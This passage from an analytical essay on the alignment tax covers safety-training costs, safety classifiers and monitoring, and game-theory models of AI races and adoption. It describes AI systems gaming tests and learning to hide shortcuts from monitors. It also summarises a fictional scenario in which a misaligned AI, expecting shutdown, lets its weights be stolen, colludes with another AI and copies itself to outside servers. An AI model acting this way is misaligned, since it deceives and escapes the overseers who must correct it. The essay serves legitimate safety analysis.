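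A careful developer would probably lose far less than 31 points. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips, and every example taught the model to think briefly and then refuse. DeepSeek, by contrast, tried to improve R1's harmlessness and reasoning in the same stage. The SafeChain paper even reported better reasoning on some tests after using SafeChain, but Huang and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

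The rise in harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4% is more worrying, because it came from the training that made the model more capable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed research up to June 2025, similarly found that leading reasoning models often had safety weaknesses at least as bad as those of earlier models. Developers may therefore have to repeat their safety work each time they find a new way to improve their models.

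### Protecting abilities during safety training

If safety training does damage by changing parameters that other skills depend on, one remedy is to block those particular changes. Sun and colleagues do this with a method called orthogonal gradient projection. They take small sets of general material, such as reasoning and coding questions, and calculate how the model's error on each set depends on its parameters. The result for set i is a gradient, gᵢ. A small change Δθ in the parameters alters the error on that set by approximately

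gᵢ · Δθ

so a change at right angles to gᵢ leaves the error almost as it was. The method removes from each safety update the part that lies along these protected directions:

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here g is the gradient for safety training, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the protected directions. Suppose a model has only two parameters and its general skills depend on the first, so the protected direction is (1, 0). If the safety gradient is (3, 4), the method uses (0, 4) instead. The first parameter does not change, and the model still learns most of what it would have learned from the safety examples.

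Sun and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Compared with ordinary two-stage safety training, it raised the average gain from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. These averages combine safety tests with tests of truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness, so they show a better overall trade-off but don't measure how much of the alignment tax remains. The calculation is also approximate, and the protected directions shift as the model learns, so the method has to recalculate them periodically.

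Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the outputs of the model's individual layers. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs K by a table of weights W. Any change Δ for which ΔK = 0 leaves the output exactly as it was, because

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

Niu and colleagues record K while the model works on general tasks, then keep only the part of each safety update that meets this condition. They tested the method on a Qwen model and a Llama model, both similar in size to Sun and colleagues' models, and found almost no loss across seven general tests and better results than existing methods across seven safety tests. The method added negligible computing and needed only 40% of a public safety dataset.

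The guarantee covers only the inputs in K, so it does not protect skills that the researchers did not sample. Sampling more skills leaves fewer directions in which the model can learn to be safe, and with sufficiently varied inputs, no change would meet the condition exactly. Niu and colleagues avoid this problem by treating directions that the general tasks barely use as unused.

Other researchers have tried simpler remedies. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* lists several, including freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* selects training examples of moderate difficulty and uses rewards that can be checked automatically. A company could try any of these methods without much expense, but it is less clear how much a frontier developer would gain. The models in both projection studies had 7 or 8 billion parameters.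 Bai and colleagues found no overall loss in models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, so a much larger model might gain less from this protection.

### Alignment during pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* studies misaligned choices rather than harmful requests. Its baseline is a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary web text. The treated model had the same training plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. Both models then answered questions that offered an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

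The baseline chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the treated model 9%. On separate questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models received the same instruction and safety training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were still 34% and 9%.

The performance tax was at most four percentage points on average across seven tests of ability, though a loss at that upper limit could matter to a company whose rivals are nearly level with it. The development tax looks modest. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, but adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining captured most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to a model it had nearly finished.

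The benefit is harder to judge than the alignment tax. A model that chooses an option in a written question might not act accordingly, and a model that has read millions of documents about well-behaved AI may only have learned which option such an AI would pick. Still, the results suggest that reducing misaligned choices need not carry a higher alignment tax than reducing harmful answers.

### Costs that averages miss

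Tests in English may understate the alignment tax for developers whose users speak other languages. Yoon and colleagues compared models from Meta, Alibaba and Google with and without refusals, using questions in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The models had 27 to 72 billion parameters. In most cases outside English, safety training reduced helpfulness more and gave less protection than it did in English. In Chinese, protection was about as good as in English, but most of the models still lost more helpfulness. The gap was generally wider in languages with less training text.

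Some drawbacks of safety methods don't show up in test scores or computing bills. Reasoning models sometimes write that they are about to take a shortcut, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem. A developer could reduce such passages by penalising them during training, but the model might learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

If developers don't train on a model's reasoning, it stays useful to people who want to know what the model is doing. But developers then give up a tempting training signal and may have to discourage shortcuts in slower ways. The signal could be worthless if it mainly teaches concealment, yet still tempt a developer in a hurry, who would see the cleaner reasoning at once but discover any concealment only by looking for it.

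### Monitoring models in use

Some safety methods add separate systems to monitor the model instead of changing the model itself. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are language models that check users' requests and Claude's answers, and block material on subjects such as chemical weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing required to run the model and led to refusals of another 0.38% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, or about one request in 260. With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of test attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% without them.

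Sharma and colleagues considered these costs compatible with practical use. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Yet *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which presents their successor, says the same costs had made the first system less viable to deploy. Both views are reasonable. The 23.7% overhead is more than twice the 10% tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market, though Anthropic accepted it. But computing is only one of the expenses a company has to recover from its customers, so the overhead need not raise prices by nearly that much.

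The successor saves computing by screening in two stages. The first classifier needs little computing and checks all traffic, passing only suspicious conversations to a second that needs more. Suppose the second classifier would add 50% to the computing needed to run the model if it checked everything, while the first adds 1% and passes on 2% of conversations. The total overhead is then 1% + (2% × 50%) = 2%. The system also uses probes, simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activity and so need little extra computing.

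*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, or one request in 2,000, and a 40-fold reduction in computing relative to a new classifier that reads each answer in the context of the whole conversation. Because the reduction is not measured against the first system, dividing that system's 23.7% overhead by 40 would not give the new overhead. Still, the overhead has clearly become much less of an obstacle.

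These classifiers guard against misuse by people. OpenAI has also introduced monitoring for misalignment, which covers all tool use by its Astra model outside the company. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI calls the computing cost significant. This kind of cost is harder to spread across customers than the cost of training, because a company trains a model once but has to pay for monitoring with each request.

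### Whether costs are falling

Individual methods seem to need fewer resources after their first version. OpenAI cut the time for feedback training from nine months to three, and Anthropic found a way to screen conversations without running its most resource-intensive classifier on all of them. But it is hard to say whether the total alignment tax is falling, because developers keep adding abilities and safeguards. Reasoning training brought back harmful answers that earlier training had reduced, and AI systems that use tools need monitoring that a simple chatbot did not. The studies also use too many different baselines and measures to combine into a single trend.

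Only a weak form of premise 2 is true of the methods companies can use today. Teaching a model to follow instructions has a negative tax. Careful safety training seems to lower scores by a few points at most, and the best techniques may barely lower them at all. The heavy losses come from crude training on narrow data, and a company selling a product would be unlikely to ship a model trained that way. Monitoring adds a more persistent overhead, but Anthropic's experience suggests that engineers can reduce it considerably.

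A low alignment tax means little if the method does not make a model as safe as its score suggests. *EvalSafetyGap* concludes from 373 studies that safety scores can improve while the alignment they are supposed to measure remains uncertain. It cites cases in which frontier models exploited the test instead of completing the task. Most of the figures on safety training and classifiers concern refusals and helpfulness, which people can check by reading the answers. It would be harder to check whether a very capable system had hidden goals.

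Methods for dealing with hidden goals may also be quite different from today's. Scientist AI, for example, is a proposed design for systems that explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Proposals like this would replace the kind of product that companies now sell, and their alignment tax could be far larger than a few points on a test. Nobody has yet shown that any method reliably removes hidden goals from a system more capable than its developers, so researchers have no working example whose tax they could measure.

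## How competition penalises developers who pay for safety

Premise 3 is that a developer that accepts an alignment tax falls behind rivals that do not. Leike worried that customers in competitive markets can easily switch between similar products. If one company's alignment work makes its model worse at some task, customers who need that task have a reason to buy from someone else. Switching is especially easy for customers who reach the model through an API, which connects their software to the developer's, because they can often send the same requests to a different model.

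Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with conservative safety restrictions, which made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and became more widely used. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* warns that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. For instance, Stable Diffusion was free to download, which could explain much of its popularity. The example therefore fits premise 3 but doesn't show how many users OpenAI lost because of the restrictions. In some markets, moreover, customers pay extra for safety.

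Most other work on the premise consists of mathematical models of races. The penalty for safety is an assumption in these models, so they can't be used to estimate how large it is. They are useful for working out what developers would do if the penalty were a certain size.

### A race with a single winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model has five parts:

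- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e.

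The teams' enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The weight of capability is μ. When μ is large, the most capable team usually wins, and cutting safety gains a team little.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. This has two effects:

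1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/μ.
2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less safe by ε. This costs it ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

This holds when μ is below en. When μ is en or more, every team chooses complete safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Teams could reach it through a race to the bottom, in which each cuts safety a little because the others have.

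The number of teams matters because it affects the loss in step 2. The extra chance of winning is ε/μ regardless of the number of teams, but a team with more rivals is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity to 0.5 lowers these probabilities to 0% and 60%.

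A lower alignment tax has the same effect as a higher μ. In the basic model, complete safety lowers a team's score by 1. If a better method lowered it by only 0.2, differences in capability would be five times as large relative to that loss, as if μ had risen from 1 to 5. Five teams with e = 1 would then all choose complete safety, and the risk would fall from 80% to zero. This result is fairly hopeful if the alignment taxes of the methods that matter turn out to be as small as those of today's methods.

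Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. The table uses their formulas with μ = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

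A team that knows its own capability but not its rivals' takes more risks when it is weak. If all the teams are weak, the winner will have taken large risks.

When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead of the second team, and each team values a rival's safe win half as much as its own (e = 0.5). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing just under 0.4. Overtaking would be worth about 0.4 to the second team, and letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, where overtaking is no longer worthwhile. It still wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster. If it were 0.5 ahead, it could be completely safe.

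The harm from information and from extra teams varies. If capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be weak. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

The model's main limitation for a multipolar takeoff is its assumption that only the winner's safety matters. In the model, a careless team that finishes second does no harm because the race is over. When several developers deploy comparable systems, a less successful developer could still cause a disaster even if the leader is perfectly careful. The model gives a reason why a safety method might go unused, but it doesn't cover the danger that developers who don't adopt the method pose to everyone else.

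### Labs that share one danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Any lab can cause a catastrophe, which would destroy the business of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win it.

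Delay can reduce risk because safety knowledge accumulates over time and makes every later stage less dangerous, but it can also increase risk because the labs spend longer with dangerous systems. Gan measures the net effect as the value of a month, V, defined as the reduction in cumulative hazard if all three labs take a month longer. Cumulative hazard, H, is a running total of danger that corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

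A month's delay costs a racing lab 2.75% of its expected payoff. Of this, 0.25% is ordinary discounting of later income and 2.5% is the lower chance of winning the prize. But if only one of three labs delays, hazard falls by V/3, so the lab accepts the delay only if V is at least 3 × 2.75% = 8.25%. Under a common rule, which binds every lab equally, nobody's chance of winning changes. The month then costs each lab 0.25% and lowers hazard by the whole of V, so delay is worthwhile whenever V exceeds 0.25%. In general, racing labs stop slowing down at

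V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of arriving a month earlier and π the prize's share of the industry's final value. Under a common rule the labs keep slowing down until V = r.

| Scenario | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
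| Three labs, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, unlimited delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Labs go faster when racing than under the common rule because they compete for the prize and because each ignores the harm its speed may do to the other two. Removing the contest alone lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. If labs first start counting all the harm their research may do, the risk falls to 33% with the contest still in place, and the contest then accounts for only 39% of the difference. On average over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65%. Neither reason alone would produce a race this fast, because a lab that ignores most of the harm gives more weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

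One lab's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule. If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve. Most of that drop comes from the careful lab's own cut, since the risk would have been about 61% if its rivals had stayed at 50%.

Gan's model penalises a lab for safety work only when that work delays it. A lab that moves computing from customers to safety research loses nothing, because the model leaves income from customers during takeoff out of the labs' calculations. The relevant alignment tax is therefore Leike's time-to-deployment tax. If a safety method takes three months, as OpenAI's feedback training eventually did, and two equally advanced rivals skip it, then with Gan's numbers the careful lab's chance of winning the prize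 falls from 33% to about 29%, and its expected payoff falls by 7–8%. A company might accept such a loss once, but would find it harder to accept for every new safety method.

### When every lab adopts and the risk stays high

Gan finds that the risk stays high even when every lab takes the same safety measure, which is the paper's most awkward result for the argument about adoption. If all three labs spend 25% of their computing on safety instead of 5%, the risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%. If a common rule also sets their speed, it falls to 4.1%. Without that rule, the risk stays higher partly because extra safety makes speed less dangerous, so the labs race harder and spend all the remaining 75% of their computing on capability research. The labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If each month of it yields 50% more knowledge, the risk would fall to 51% at their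 old pace, but it falls only to 59% because they speed up.

If Gan is right, labs have to agree not to use up the extra safety by going faster, even if they all adopt safety methods. But the result depends on how much safety a larger research budget produces. Gan assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated computing and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing used for it, so a budget five times as large produces knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. A method that reliably aligned any system would reduce the danger at every speed. The result is therefore most relevant if safety comes from slow, cumulative learning, and less relevant if somebody finds a technique that others can simply copy.

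Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that several companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model each lab gains as much from going faster as it did before, and the race doesn't slow. The audits could still lower the risk by improving safety work, though faster racing would probably cancel some of that benefit here too.

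If every lab published every capability finding immediately, open source could slow the labs without any rule. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also move all three forward together, so each would take account of all the danger its research adds. The labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs publish with delays and keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Releasing a finished model's weights, as Moonshot does, is also quite different from sharing research as it happens.

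All these figures come from assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75% are from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research, then sets the value of finishing early so that the labs would choose that share. Gan therefore assumes the speed of the race and derives the 69 months from it.

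If the risk from racing is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for 44% of the difference on average. If takeoff at full speed would last less than about 13 months, labs would not choose the assumed pace however much or little they valued finishing early. The assumption that safety researchers learn as time passes matters even more. Without it, delay would only prolong the danger, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

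The common rule is also extreme, since 0.06% of computing is close to a halt. It is easier to imagine a government imposing the version with at most 12 months' delay, which still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

### More competitors and subsidies for one of them

Gan finds that the risk is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also conclude that more firms mean more danger. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed.

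But Polborn (2025) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, with a model in which additional players make everyone less reckless. In that model the danger comes from having any rival, so risk rises when the number of competitors goes from one to two. All players end up as reckless as the most reckless one, even if they value the prize differently. "Fewer developers is safer" is therefore not a general result of these models. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model it depends on the fixed pool of resources, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model it depends on what the teams know.

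The models also differ on whether competitors slow down when one firm does. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers behind *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* work, reports that a firm that credibly commits to a slower and safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, when one of three equal labs slows slightly, the others also slow if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab keeps without winning, and speed up if it is worth less. Persuading one company to be careful could therefore reduce the danger either more or less than that company's own share of it would suggest.

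An outsider might instead help a careful developer by making its computing cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this with developers that buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. The alignment tax appears as a number θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. In their typical case, doubling the computing a developer spends on both purposes multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by

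2^((1 − θ)/2)

When computing gets cheaper for everyone, the odds that AI is safe improve by 41% if the tax parameter θ is 0, stay the same if θ is 1, and fall by 29% if θ is 2. Cheaper computing therefore makes AI safer only if the tax is low enough.

A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy often makes disaster more likely, because the race remains close and every developer has reason to cut corners. Jensen and colleagues note that the result for large subsidies assumes that the reward for winning is fixed. A developer that wanted better AI for its own sake, and not just to beat its rivals, might spend the subsidy on performance instead of safety.

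Which developer to subsidise depends on who can cause a disaster. If only the winner of the race can, and one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, it is better to subsidise the more worried developer. This is not reliably true if any developer can cause a disaster. One likely reason is that the subsidy pushes the less worried rival to cut corners, which can then lead to a disaster even if that rival loses. This second case is more relevant to a multipolar takeoff, so the case for subsidising the more careful developer is weaker than it seems. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general.

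### Whether greater danger slows the race

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms will keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, if the market is large enough. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes this idea the centre of a two-player model. Suppose AGI is worth V, costs I to deploy and turns out safe with probability π. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

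Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. A player deploys first whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

With π = 0.5, I = 10 and D = 100, a player deploys as soon as AGI is worth 20, although deploying has a positive expected value only once it is worth 120. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If the disaster does twice as much harm (D = 200), the player still deploys at 20, but the region extends to 220.

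The problem gets worse if each player thinks it is the safer one, because a sincere concern for safety then becomes a reason to deploy first. Suppose a player puts its own chance of safe deployment at 50% and its rival's at 40%, and a disaster would mean a loss of 100 points. By the player's estimate, deploying first reduces the expected loss by 10 points. That fully offsets what the player loses by deploying, so it will deploy AGI however little AGI is worth.

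Tan suggests either sharing the prize or making the developer liable for the disaster. In the example, promising the loser about 45% of the value would delay deployment until AGI was worth 220, the value at which deployment would also benefit the two players together. Liability would have to equal twice the cost of the disaster to cause the same delay, which is more than any company could pay if the disaster were a global catastrophe. Tan therefore recommends that developers post collateral in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without safety certification.

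Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that danger does restrain firms if there is enough of it. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 to a maximum of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the hazard λ, the rate at which disaster would strike if they raced:

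- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Racing together raises both firms' profits by more than the danger takes away.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, two outcomes are possible. Both firms may race, or both may keep pace with safety research.
- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable. A leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

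With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing themselves, but they can get stuck in a race. In one example at this hazard, a leader slows until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing, and the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed. Even a penalty this small can be enough to keep the race going.

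Tan varies how bad a disaster is, while Fudenberg and Koh vary how likely it is. Likelihood also matters in Tan's model. If the chance of safe deployment falls from 50% to 25%, the value at which a player deploys rises from 20 to 40.

The two models differ more fundamentally on what happens when a firm waits. In Tan's model, the rival then deploys with the same chance of disaster, so waiting does not reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the rival may wait too, which gives safety research time to catch up. Tan acknowledges that another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, allows stable cooperation when the two sides choose before the race starts. Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy is plausible for the last days of a race between enemies, but less plausible for companies that release a new model every few months and can see what the others do.

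Fudenberg and Koh are also more optimistic about safety research than Gan. In their model, faster safety progress makes it easier for firms to keep to a safe pace, whereas Gan's labs respond to better safety research by speeding up. Much of the difference probably comes from timing. Gan's labs each choose one level of effort for the whole takeoff and cannot react to one another, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can reward a rival's restraint by slowing down too. Even so, racing can remain an equilibrium in their model when safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

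### Whether firms should know how their rivals are doing

Information about a rival's progress also has a different effect when firms can react to each other. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety once, so learning that a rival is close can only affect how much safety they give up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that exceeds the safe pace can expect its rival to start racing as soon as the rival notices. If the rival sees only deployed models, the firm can speed up in secret while it keeps its newest model internal, and the lead it builds in that time is permanent. At moderate levels of danger, firms therefore keep to the safe pace only if rivals would notice a violation soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their internal progress.

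Transparency is less clearly helpful when firms doubt that their rivals will ever stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop developing but can never restart. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop at a limited level of danger. If detection is slow enough, both may continue until disaster is certain. The paper then adds the possibility that a rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When firms think this is likely, they race until disaster whatever else they know. When they trust each other moderately, somewhat faster detection can do harm, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

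## How many developers have to adopt a safety method

Premise 4 is that a few developers who don't adopt a safety method can endanger everyone with their misaligned systems. If that is true, nearly every developer has to adopt the method before it provides most of its benefit. If careful developers can protect everyone from careless ones, adoption by the few largest developers may be enough.

Economists study a similar problem with public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to provide them. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that people's contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. Varian illustrates three of these with city walls in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In the total effort case, a wall's strength depends on the sum of everyone's work. In the weakest link case, attackers climb over at the lowest point, so the city's safety depends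 on whoever builds the least. In the best shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

Finding an alignment method is a best-shot problem, because only one team has to succeed, as long as it publishes its method. Adoption is a weakest-link problem, meaning every developer has to use the method, if a single misaligned system can cause a catastrophe and nobody can stop it.

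In Varian's model, each person gains v if the system works and pays c for each unit of effort. Suppose, as an illustration, that x units of effort make the system safe with probability 1 − e^(−x), so each extra unit helps less than the one before. Someone acting alone keeps adding effort until the next bit costs as much as it is worth, which happens when the probability of safety reaches

1 − c/v

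A developer for whom v is ten times c stops at 90% safety, and one for whom v is twice c stops at 50%. Under total effort or best shot, the more concerned developer makes all the effort and both get 90% safety. Under weakest link, both get 50%, because the more concerned developer gains nothing by making more effort than the other. Varian also finds that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people with different costs join, since a larger group is more likely to include someone whose cost of taking care is very high.

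One advantage of weakest-link problems is that nobody can free ride, because a builder who skimps lowers the whole wall and suffers along with everyone else. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) argued that free riding should be least common in weakest-link problems and most common in best-shot ones, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. Hirshleifer thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters.

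AI developers have less reason to behave this well. A company that doesn't believe misalignment is real sees almost no benefit in preventing it, so its v is close to zero, and under weakest link its low effort sets the level of safety for everyone. The company may also win a race by being careless, whereas a builder who neglects the city wall gains only free time.

### Six developers

A small calculation shows what is at stake. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose six developers each have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe without a certain safety method and a 1% chance with it. If k of them adopt the method and their chances are independent, the total risk is

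1 − 0.8^(6 − k) × 0.99^k

| Developers using the method | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 6 | 6% |

The first adopter lowers the risk by about 6 percentage points and the last by about 18. Once five have adopted, most of the remaining risk comes from the sixth developer; the other five alone would pose a risk of about 5%. This is still milder than a pure weakest-link problem, in which the first five adoptions would not lower the risk at all.

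The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Suppose instead that a single unknown fact about AI determines whether all systems built without the method are catastrophic or none are. If there is a 20% chance that all are, the total risk with no adopters is 20%, far below the 74% under independence. But the risk is still 20% after five developers adopt the method, because the sixth developer's system is dangerous in the same circumstances. Only the last adoption lowers it, to 1% if the treated systems also fail together. Correlation therefore makes the situation less dangerous overall and more like a true weakest link. A flaw in the method could also make every adopter fail at once.

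Assuming independence also means assuming that no system affects another. In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three American companies are a month apart in AI development. The leading company's system, Agent-4, is misaligned and expects its developers to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The leading Chinese system is also misaligned, and the two systems work together. Agent-4 then sends copies of itself to cryptocurrency farms and small data centres, and later posts its weights online for any government to run. Meanwhile, the US president forces the leading company to sell most of its computing power to a more careful rival.

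We can't learn from a story like this how likely any of these events are, but it shows how the simple calculation could be wrong in either direction. Two misaligned systems that cooperate may be much more dangerous than two that act separately, but early accidents can make developers more careful. Earlier in the scenario, after one company's model causes four deaths in a hospital, the company raises the share of its computing that it devotes to safety from 4% to 9%.

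### Whether aligned systems can hold the rest in check

The main reason to doubt premise 4 is that aligned systems would oppose a takeover by misaligned ones. If the aligned systems are as capable and control far more resources, they should be able to compete with the misaligned systems or defend people against them.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano considers a world in which misaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor had argued that people could divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the misaligned AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people should keep about 99% of the total. This argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain long-term influence, people with similar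 resources have an equivalent one. "Stealing" here means imitation. If the AI gets rich by building solar farms, people can tell their own AI systems to do the same.

The influence also has to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it. A misaligned AI may already have precise goals while people are still arguing about theirs, and flexible influence lets people keep up with the AI in the meantime.

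Christiano recognised many exceptions. If nobody has solved alignment, people can't imitate a misaligned AI's strategy, because they have no trustworthy system to carry it out. The AI might also threaten to kill people, who may have no equivalent threat if the AI is less fragile than they are. People who care less than the AI about the distant future will spend more of their resources now. Christiano thought this would give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics.

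In a comment, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, replied that even a one-time advantage could make humanity lose much of the future's value. Christiano agreed that people might mishandle the long-term future, and added another exception. Even after researchers understand alignment, some people may hand their resources to a misaligned system because it seems like a good idea at the time, and each such transfer would reduce the 99%.

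Wei Dai's more fundamental objection is that a corrigible AI, one that stays under its user's control and accepts correction, respects the user's wishes even when they are mistaken. A misaligned AI has no such handicap and can exploit these mistakes. Its best strategies may also be too subtle for people to understand, and it is unclear how people could then direct their own systems to copy them. Wei Dai concluded that nobody should assume by default that strategy-stealing will succeed. If it fails, it might make more sense to seek a big enough lead to prevent misaligned systems from arising, or to get the world's governments to coordinate.

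Christiano answered that instructions to an AI need not be as narrow as "start a car company". A user could ask it to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano had narrow wishes in mind when arguing that such an AI would be safe and broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano's earlier examples had included an AI that schedules an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano explained that these narrow systems were steps in training. He said the finished AI would do what its user would want after reflection, and would know as much as a misaligned AI about which resources are useful.

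This partly answers the objection. But a user who can't follow the AI's plan has to trust its judgement about what they would want after reflection, and that trust is justified only if the AI is very well aligned. A safety method that makes models refuse dangerous requests, or admit to cheating on tests, would fall well short of that standard of alignment. Strategy-stealing therefore reduces the need for universal adoption only if the method is extremely good.

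### How long a majority lasts

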